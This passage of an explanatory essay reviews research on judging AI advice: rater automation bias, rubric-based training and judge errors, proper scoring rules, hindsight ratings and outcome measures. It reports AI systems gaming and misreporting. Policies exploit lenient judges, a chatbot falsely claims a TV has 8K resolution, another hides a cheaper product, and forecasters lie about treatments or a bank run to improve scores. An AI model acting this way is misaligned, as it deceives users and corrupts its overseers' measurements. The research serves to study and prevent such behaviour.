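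Raters with more expertise don't always find more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience compared physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to 70 questions about medicines. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of ChatGPT's replies, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Each preferred the physician's reply in at least 97% of cases, but their agreement about which replies contained errors was too low to be reliable by the study's standard. This matters for written criteria because a grader applying them has to identify what is wrong with an answer, not just choose the better one.

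Several experiments gave doctors wrong advice to test more directly whether an AI system can mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The drop was more than a third smaller for the very experienced readers, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong.

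Evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive to an expert. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. The advice helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had answered correctly and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, and only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. Checking sources carefully would help, but experts don't always do it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists assessed answers about research papers, and only one of ten checked the citations without first coming across a mistake.

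Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower. In a later trial of 72 physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, participants did better when each recommendation came with an accuracy rating from three other models.

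All these doctors were using advice to solve cases rather than grading someone else's answer. A paid rater may be more critical, since the job is to find fault. But a rater may also be easier to sway, because raters usually read the assistant's answer first, whereas the 46 physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the model's. None of the studies compared experts with lay raters on outputs from before and after training, so nobody has measured how much harder it is for a trained system to mislead experts.

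### What physicians can tell from a text

Expert approval can also be real and well informed yet provide little evidence about patients. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built Dr. CaBot, an AI system that imitates the physicians who reason through difficult cases in a long-running *New England Journal of Medicine* series. Given the facts of a case, it searches the medical literature and writes a discussion of the possible diagnoses.

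Five physicians read pairs of discussions for 31 cases, one by CaBot and one by the original physician, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly for 16 of the 62 texts. Guessing would have given about 31, so the readers evidently saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. This evidence is weaker than 62 independent trials would be, because a reader who mislabels one text of a pair will normally mislabel the other. One reader praised CaBot's "human speech patterns" and thought the physician's text sounded like AI. For 22 of the cases, the readers also scored CaBot higher for overall quality, justification, citations and how engaging it was for learners.

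Physicians rated CaBot's text as better reasoned and better sourced than an expert's. Presentation may explain some of the difference, since the researchers had refined the system using physicians' feedback on other cases and had written its instructions to match the published style.

The researchers separately tested whether CaBot's diagnoses were correct, using referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses other doctors had failed to identify. CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene for 46 of them, but for most of the 72, the answer counted as correct was only the leading hypothesis of the specialists who reviewed the case. Of the 26 patients with a diagnosis from a full evaluation, CaBot correctly diagnosed 13. Some letters already mentioned the diagnosis, and in a set of 26 that didn't, CaBot correctly identified it in 8.

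Even a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment and the treatment works, and the study did not follow any patient's treatment. A developer who trained CaBot on the five readers' scores would be rewarding persuasive discussions of diagnoses, which need not be correct or improve anyone's health.

### Three places for judgment in a rubric

A rubric narrows what the expert or model has to decide. Instead of asking how good an answer is, developers ask whether it contains particular things. HealthBench divides the points that an answer collects, including any deductions, by the most it could have earned:

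$$S(\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j p_j\, c_j(\hat{y})}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, which can be negative, and $c_j$ is again 1 or 0. A rubric of this kind for the man with the tight chest might have three criteria:

- tells him to have his heart checked promptly (+5)
- names the signs that call for an ambulance (+3)
- tells him that a strained muscle is the cause (−4)

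Answer A, which sends him to a doctor and lists the signs, scores 8/8. Suppose that training has taught the policy to add the ambulance signs to answer B, which blames a strained muscle and mentions a doctor only near the end. The score of B now depends on decisions that people or models make about the rubric:

| Decision | Score of the extended answer B |
|---|---|
| The late mention of a doctor counts as "promptly" | (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.50 |
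| It doesn't count | (3 − 4)/8 = −0.13 |
| It counts, and the muscle penalty is 1 point instead of 4 | (5 + 3 − 1)/8 = 0.88 |
| It counts, and nobody thought of the muscle penalty | (5 + 3)/8 = 1.00 |

In the last row, B ties with A. So judgment enters when someone chooses the criteria, weights them, or decides whether an answer meets them. The wording of the criteria also matters. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that rubrics are written in ordinary language and have its usual ambiguities. The word "promptly" is an example.

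People normally settle the criteria and weights before training starts, which does make the evaluator more independent. But the policy can still benefit from whatever the criteria leave out. A grader also has to read an answer before deciding whether it meets a criterion, so the answer's wording can influence the decision.

### When the judge gives too much credit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured both problems. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that AI models generated, so this part of the study tests written criteria but not criteria written by experts.

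The training runs differed in the model judge that applied the rubrics. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers on the same criteria, but the training did not use its scores.

Both the training judge's score and the panel's can rise if the policy is really improving. To isolate the undeserved part, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit:

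$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not do so 25 training steps earlier, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge started crediting 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejected 40 of them, the rate would be 40%.

| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
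|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the panel rejected most of the new credit the policy earned late in training. Policies two and four times the size showed the same rise in the medical setting. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed much lower but never came close to zero.

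The rate is a share, so it can rise either because the policy finds more of the judge's errors or because it runs out of real improvements. HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, gives a separate check on the medical runs. Under the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the training score kept climbing. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Late training under the weak judge therefore made the answers somewhat worse by an outside standard, though they were still better than at the start.

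The researchers treat the reference panel, which consists of models, as a better judge rather than as the truth. They compared all the judges with human experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers. In medicine, the panel members' macro-F1 was 80 to 81 out of 100, the strong judge's was 80 and the weak judge's was 76. The strong and weak judges were only four points apart, but training a policy against each gave very different results. A judge's agreement with experts on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to how reliable its scores will be once a policy is trained against it.

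The researchers used a model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, for example when an answer had to name and explain the signs that call for an ambulance but only named them. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer never stated, such as urgency inferred from a recommendation to see a cardiologist. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge, but the mix was nearly the same for both, so several judges may well share weaknesses.

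These mistakes are errors of reading, and a judge can make any of them without liking the answer. Training rewards answers that cause these errors just as it rewards answers the judge likes. Criteria can therefore reduce the role of liking while the policy is still rewarded for how its text affects the judge.

The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside panel. They had the policy write answers after seeing the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods shrank as long as real quality was improving. Under the weak judges, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training score gave no sign that training should stop.

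### When the criteria leave something out

A better judge can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this by comparing the medical model trained with the strong judge with its base model. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

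The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to faults it should avoid or claims whose truth the judge had to check. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy met 60% of the criteria asking for safety disclaimers, up from 26%, but its answers also contained more false claims. The researchers suggest that it is much easier for rubric writers to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. They call the link between this imbalance and the drop in quality a correlation, since they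 didn't train on a rebalanced rubric.

The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either, because their instructions also set criteria that favour the kind of answer the base model gave. They had to rate conciseness among other qualities, pay special attention to false claims, and prefer a shorter accurate answer to a long list with several errors. A frightened patient might be better off with the longer answer. The result shows that the rubric and a reasonable broader standard can lead to sharply different judgements of which model is better, but neither measured anyone's health.

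Rubrics written by physicians seem to reduce the conflict. In HealthBench, penalties and similar criteria make up 22.5% of the weight. When the researchers repeated the comparison with HealthBench's questions and criteria, the trained model's overall rating without the rubric was only 0.24 points below the base model's, instead of 1.02. But that model had still trained on the automatic rubrics, so the study doesn't show what training on the physicians' criteria would do. As *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, HealthBench Professional, a later test with 525 cases, adjusts its score for length because length can sway automatic graders.

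### Why unscored qualities lose out

Economists have a general explanation for this pattern. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a worker has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI systems. They assume that an answer has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited effort to divide among the qualities.

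Let $w_i$ be how much quality $i$ really matters to the developer and $r_i$ the weight it has in the score. The system behaves as if the weights were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives the system instead of the developer's real aim. An unscored quality keeps only the second part of its weight.

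Suppose that coverage and accuracy matter equally and that each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of effort is then best and gives the answer a total value of 1.41. If the rubric scores only coverage, with $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the system puts 80% of its effort into coverage and 20% into accuracy, and the total value falls to 1.34. At $\lambda = 0.9$, accuracy gets about 1% of the effort, and the total value falls to 1.09.

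Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation, not a bug that developers can simply fix. Their proof shows only that an unscored quality gets no more effort than it would under the ideal division of effort, and usually less. That quality could still improve during training if the system also became more capable. The proof also assumes that each quality takes separate effort. If checking facts helped an answer cover more of them, rewarding coverage could improve accuracy too. In the rubric experiment, factual correctness fell below its starting level, which is worse than the theorem requires. Conciseness fell more directly, because the policy raised its coverage by writing more.

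### Hiding some of the criteria

One proposed remedy is to make the rubric less predictable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step:

$$\tilde{r}(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

The value $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is used in that step and 0 if it is dropped. All answers to the same question are scored on the same selection of criteria, so the comparison between them remains fair. If the policy has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organisation, the summary now raises the score only in steps that use that criterion.

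The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check quality on other tests. Without dropout, the largest model's score on a hard subset of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising. Claude's scores over steps 400 to 600 averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half of the criteria dropped. On science questions, the score was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. Across all the models, the largest gains from dropout were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science.

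Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points when dropout removed half of the criteria. The peaks were nearly equal, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would get a better model than one who relied on dropout and kept training. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

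Dropout is only a partial remedy because, on average, it leaves each criterion's relative weight in training unchanged. It adds noise, mostly to the rewards of answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers' intuition is that this noise is why dropout helps, but they don't present it as an established mechanism. Dropout helps less when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same trick and each is dropped independently half of the time, the trick goes unrewarded only a quarter of the time. Removing similar criteria together worked better. Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, such as a penalty for blaming a muscle if the rubric for the man with the tight chest lacks one.

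*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training begins. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. One model writes bad answers that satisfy the whole rubric, a second confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt, and policies trained on them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The search can catch only the faults that the second model recognises, so if that model also treats chest tightness after joining a gym as usually harmless, answer B can pass every round.

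## Can measured outcomes replace raters?

A developer could score an assistant's advice by what happens to the person who follows it, instead of having a rater or model judge grade the answer. Kazeev and Phan argue for this. They would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, a medical recommendation by clinical results, and advice about a quarrel by whether the relationship recovers. Someone would register each measure before the system gives any advice.

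Their main reason is that an outcome, unlike a rater, "cannot be flattered". They grant that a system can still exploit the gap between an outcome and its measurement, but expect this gap to be narrower than the one between a benefit and a rater's opinion of it. Registering the measure in advance also stops anyone from picking the best-looking result afterwards.

Kazeev and Phan suggest narrowing the remaining gap with two more tools. The first is checking the system's process, such as whether it gathered the right facts and revised its conclusions when the evidence changed. A computer can do this for a formal mathematical proof, but for medical advice someone usually has to read the system's work, so a rater is still needed. The second is proper scoring rules, which need no reader and apply whenever the advice includes a forecast.

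### Rewarding honest forecasts

Suppose the assistant tells the man with the tight chest how likely it is that a scan will find a narrowed artery. He has the scan, and the result is yes or no. A *scoring rule* turns the forecast and the result into a number. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the standard definition. Let $S(p,q)$ be the score that a forecaster expects from reporting $p$ when it believes $q$. The rule is *proper* if

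$$S(q,q) \ge S(p,q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

so that no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if every dishonest report does worse.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which charges the forecaster $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ therefore expects to lose

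$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is the expected loss from real uncertainty, which no report can reduce. The second is the expected loss added by reporting something other than $q$. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a loss of 0.24 by reporting 0.6 and 0.33 by reporting 0.9. A rater might have preferred the more confident answer, but the extra confidence adds 0.09 to the expected loss.

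For questions that resolve soon and clearly, measured outcomes can replace raters as a training signal. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained an open language model to forecast real events and rewarded it only after the events had resolved, with no annotators. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, halved. It also outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent on questions whose answers nobody yet knew, and the agent's accuracy generally rose over eight consecutive days of training.

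### When a forecast changes the event

The theory assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. If the forecaster can influence the event, it can improve its score by making the event easier to predict.

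In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the system reports probability $p$, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Three forecasts are accurate once readers have reacted to them: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so forecasting a 10% chance of a run scores as well as forecasting 90%. The system scores best with an inaccurate forecast. If it announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected loss falls to 0.054. A system trained on this score would learn to make forecasts that help ruin the bank, while its forecasting record would look excellent.

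Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which the only accurate forecast doesn't get the best expected score. Designers can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like if the question has two possible answers and the forecaster's influence is limited, but not if there are more than two answers. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that avoids it in a model where the user can carry out audits.

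Forecasts can also be self-defeating. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. In their simplest version, no forecast can be right. A correct forecast is possible if the forecaster instead predicts how many cases there would be with distancing and how many without, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

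Ordinary scoring rules still don't reliably reward that answer, because only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant about two treatments and will choose the one with the better forecast. Treatment X works for 60% of patients and treatment Y for 5%. If the assistant reports both figures honestly, the doctor picks X and the assistant's expected Brier loss is 0.24. If it says that X never works, the doctor picks Y, the expected loss is only about 0.05, and the lie goes undetected because nobody tries X. Boeken and colleagues show that developers can fix cases like this by rewarding the forecaster for the result the decision maker wants and adding a suitably scaled proper score. The assistant would then lose far more if the patient didn't recover than it would gain by predicting that outcome.

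Scoring rules are therefore safest for facts that are settled but not yet known. The assistant's forecast can't change the man's arteries before tomorrow's scan, but it can change what he does, and so affect whether he has a heart attack this year. Even the forecast about the scan may never be scored, because he may cancel the appointment if the assistant tells him the risk is negligible.

### Showing evaluators what happened next

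Another approach keeps the evaluators but tells them how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate advice straight after a conversation are really rating a prediction. Their *foresight value* is how well they expect things to go, given what the conversation has led them to believe. The *hindsight value* replaces those beliefs with a separate model of the world:

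$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and $U(s,z)$ is how well things are expected to go for a person who acts on $z$ in a world like $s$. In the foresight value, $z$ also shapes the belief $b$ about what the world is like, so a chatbot can raise the value by encouraging false hopes. In the hindsight value, the state of the world comes from the model $P_W$, which doesn't depend on the conversation, so the person's state of mind affects the value only through what they decide to do.

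Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see the features of three options, but the customer had to ask about them. In the shopping version, true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer required. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. One customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one would score 1 and the other 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended the third television, at $1,010, and said it had 8K resolution, although the listing didn't give the resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the one at $1,438.

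As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell in all three settings. One shopping chatbot ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. When evaluators learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before rating it, the same kind of training produced a lower rating of 0.41 but a higher true utility of 0.18.

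The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
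| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide here. Participants were about equally pleased with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought.

These participants tested the chatbots but didn't train them. In the main experiments, the training feedback came from simulated evaluators, and one language model simulated both the evaluators and the outcomes. Liang and colleagues checked this model against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. Its preference between two shops matched the majority's every time, and it made the same purchase decisions 95% of the time. That is reassuring for simple shopping decisions, but ten scenarios are few, and they involve clear-cut facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

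The method also leaves out outcomes that evaluators never learn about. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and found that it had adjustable racks. The evaluators learned nothing about the other dishwashers, so they did not penalize the chatbot for concealing the cheaper one. Even this very simple shop had the gap between outcome and measurement that Kazeev and Phan describe.

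For health advice, the simulated outcomes would have to come from a model with medical knowledge. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to distort a world model that isn't given the conversation. But training can still exploit mistakes the world model already makes. If the world model predicts that men whose chests tighten after joining a gym usually recover with rest, answer B, the confident one about a strained muscle, will lead to simulated recoveries and score highly. The paper's mathematical guarantee also depends on later results counting for progressively less, so that looking a limited way ahead covers most of what matters, but for someone with heart disease, the result ten years from now may matter as much as next month's.

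### Who chooses the outcome?

People still have to choose which outcome to score. An educational recommendation, for example, could be scored on whether it leads to higher earnings, more autonomy or a more cohesive society. Kazeev and Phan reply that the user's goal determines the measure, and that where people dispute the goal, choosing it is a legitimate value judgment.

This gives the user's attitudes a role in an approach meant to reduce their influence. If the man with the tight chest says he mainly wants to keep going to the gym, a score based on gym visits would match his goal but could kill him. A score based on his heart attack risk would protect him, but the company would have chosen it for him. Registering the measure in advance would also hold him to a goal he might abandon for good reasons, the same drawback that frozen preferences had for Charlie.

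Flattery can also influence some of the outcomes that Kazeev and Phan list. Whether two people have repaired their relationship depends largely on how they now regard each other. An assistant that drafts one sister's letters to the other could win the recipient over with charm and invented apologies, and the measured outcome would be excellent. A business can similarly survive by misleading its customers. Any outcome that consists of somebody's reaction, such as a reconciliation, is open to flattery, but a blocked artery isn't an outcome of that kind.

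### Late results with many causes

A large trial in Kenya shows what it takes to measure whether an AI system improves health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a language model that commented on their decisions.

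Expert reviewers preferred the records from consultations with the model. The adjusted odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the model as without it, and the odds for a treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 102 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 (2.0%) without it. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

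The experts may still have been right, because most patients in primary care recover within two weeks whatever the plan, and a better plan might prevent harm later. In the raw figures, failure was slightly less common without the model. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Even a measured outcome depends on how researchers analyse it, so they have good reason to register the analysis as well as the measure.

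The trial's central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By a standard calculation, confirming an improvement of that size would take roughly 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. Missing patients could also affect the result, because the groups differed by only eight failures, while the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the model and 29 in the other. A system that affected which patients stayed in touch could change its measured results without changing anyone's health.

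Training needs far more information than a trial like this supplies. Gunjal and colleagues' method needs scores for sixteen answers to the same question. The man on the stairs can follow at most one of them, and nobody can observe what the other fifteen would have done for him. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes rewards from real outcomes as sparse, delayed and noisy, with little guidance about which of a system's steps deserve credit. In some setups they can also encourage a model to fall back on base rates, as a health assistant would if it quoted every man with a tight chest the average risk.

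When nobody can observe the outcome, Kazeev and Phan would use substitutes that correlate with it. Most of a health assistant's training would probably depend on such substitutes. They can be much better than approval, but a correlation observed among ordinary patients may weaken once a system is trained to raise the substitute.

### Outcomes that people report

Many measures of well-being are questionnaires, so the outcome is itself someone's judgment. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who received personal advice said they followed it, but their reported well-being was no better than the control group's.

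In the questionnaire given immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone at the follow-up. A developer who used the first questionnaire as a training score would have rewarded the chatbot for steering people away from talking about their problems.

Participants who said they had followed the advice also reported larger improvements in well-being, but this was equally true of the control group, whose advice concerned hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some people may report both because they think the researchers expect it. Waiting two weeks gives the effect of a pleasant conversation time to fade, but it doesn't remove this bias.

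*Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes an asthma trial that compared patients' reports with a physical measurement of how much air they could force out of their lungs. Researchers gave 46 patients a real inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment.

| | Improvement in measured lung function | Relief that patients reported |
|---|---|---|
| Real inhaler | 20.1% | 50% |
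| Placebo inhaler | about 7.5% | 45% |
| Sham acupuncture | about 7.5% | 46% |
| No treatment | about 7.5% | 21% |

Patients reported nearly as much relief from the placebo as from the drug, but their lung test results improved no more with the placebo than with no treatment. A system scored on reported relief could earn most of the available reward through reassurance. The relief has value, because feeling able to breathe is part of being well, but a patient who feels better while their airways remain narrow may put off treatment they need.

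### Three measures of health

Mortality, a blood test and reported quality of life are all outcomes, but they involve different amounts of judgment and give an assistant different openings:

| Measure | What someone has to judge | How an assistant could improve the figure without improving health |
|---|---|---|
| Death within ten years | Almost nothing, unless only deaths from heart disease count and a doctor must decide the cause | By losing contact with the sickest patients |
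| A blood sugar test | When to take the sample and what level is too high | By telling the patient to skip meals before the test |
| Reported quality of life | How the patient's life is going, in the patient's own opinion | By lowering the patient's expectations or influencing how they answer |

The measures that depend least on judgment are not the most useful for training. Only six people died during the Kenyan trial, far too few to show which advice was better. A blood test can give a result within days, but it covers only one aspect of health. Quality of life covers much more, and an assistant can ask about it every day, but the assistant also talks to the person answering and could influence the answer.

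Mortality is also a poor target by itself, because it ignores pain, disability and what people want to be healthy for. A developer who combines the three has to decide how much each one counts, much as rubric writers weight their criteria, so the result depends on someone's view of what makes a life healthy.

### Lies that improve the outcome

Even a perfect measure of health would not solve the problem of beneficial lies. Kazeev and Phan note that exaggerated confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to stick to it, and that overstating someone's chances can get them to train for a marathon. They describe such lies as the mirror image of sycophancy, with the system deceiving people for their own good instead of for their approval.

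Developers might try to prevent this by adding a proper score for the assistant's forecasts. Suppose the man's real risk of a heart attack is 10%. If the assistant says so, he sees a doctor with probability 0.6. If it says 40%, he does so with probability 0.8. Give the assistant one point for a visit and subtract its Brier loss, ignoring for simplicity any effect of the visit on his risk:

| | Expected points for a visit | Expected Brier loss | Total |
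|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 10% | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Exaggerated: 40% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The lie scores better overall. The developer could reverse this by raising the weight on the Brier loss to more than about 2.2 times its present value, but a lie that did more good would require a still larger weight. This is why Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint instead. The assistant then looks for the honest advice with the best outcome, and it can decline to answer if no honest option is acceptable.

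A constraint needs someone or something to enforce it. Kazeev and Phan propose testing whether a system's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities when the same question is worded in different ways. Such a test could catch the inflated 40% without asking the patient's opinion, but it helps less with omissions. Their definition of dishonesty includes strategically incomplete answers, yet they let a system choose its framing and emphasis and when to give each piece of information, as an honest clinician may. The man's recovery can't show whether the assistant left out a side effect to spare him needless worry or to stop him from refusing the tablets. An evaluator has to read the conversation to decide that.

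## Can AI systems change how raters judge over time?

A rater who believes answer B, the confident account of strained chest muscles, misjudges one man's case. It would be worse if reading B also changed how she marks later answers. Researchers can tell these effects apart by asking her to judge something new without any AI output to guide her. If she judges it differently than she would have before reading B, her standards have changed. Much of the relevant research doesn't include such a test.

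### Seeing the model's answer first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called *anchoring*. Annotation tools encourage it when they show a model's suggested label next to each item. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and community health, and marked which of 20 themes applied. A control group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text labelled AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

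Unaided workers confirmed 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, while workers who saw the suggestions confirmed 81–87%, even when they knew the suggestions came from AI. All five unaided workers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its themes, compared with 38% when the form highlighted the themes in advance. The aided workers weren't rushing, since they spent longer on each excerpt and failed comprehension checks about as often as unaided workers. They also reported more confidence in their answers.

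Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to measure GPT-4's accuracy. Its F1 score, which reaches 1 when all labels match, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. The aided labels also gave a different picture of the conversations, with the theme "basing decisions on data" assigned to 19 excerpts, up from 4 in the unaided labels.

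Which themes apply is partly a matter of interpretation, so GPT-4 may have pointed out some that the workers had missed. But the labels they made with its suggestions were no longer an independent check on GPT-4. Agreement between workers would also mislead a developer who used it to measure quality, because the workers had all seen the same suggestions.

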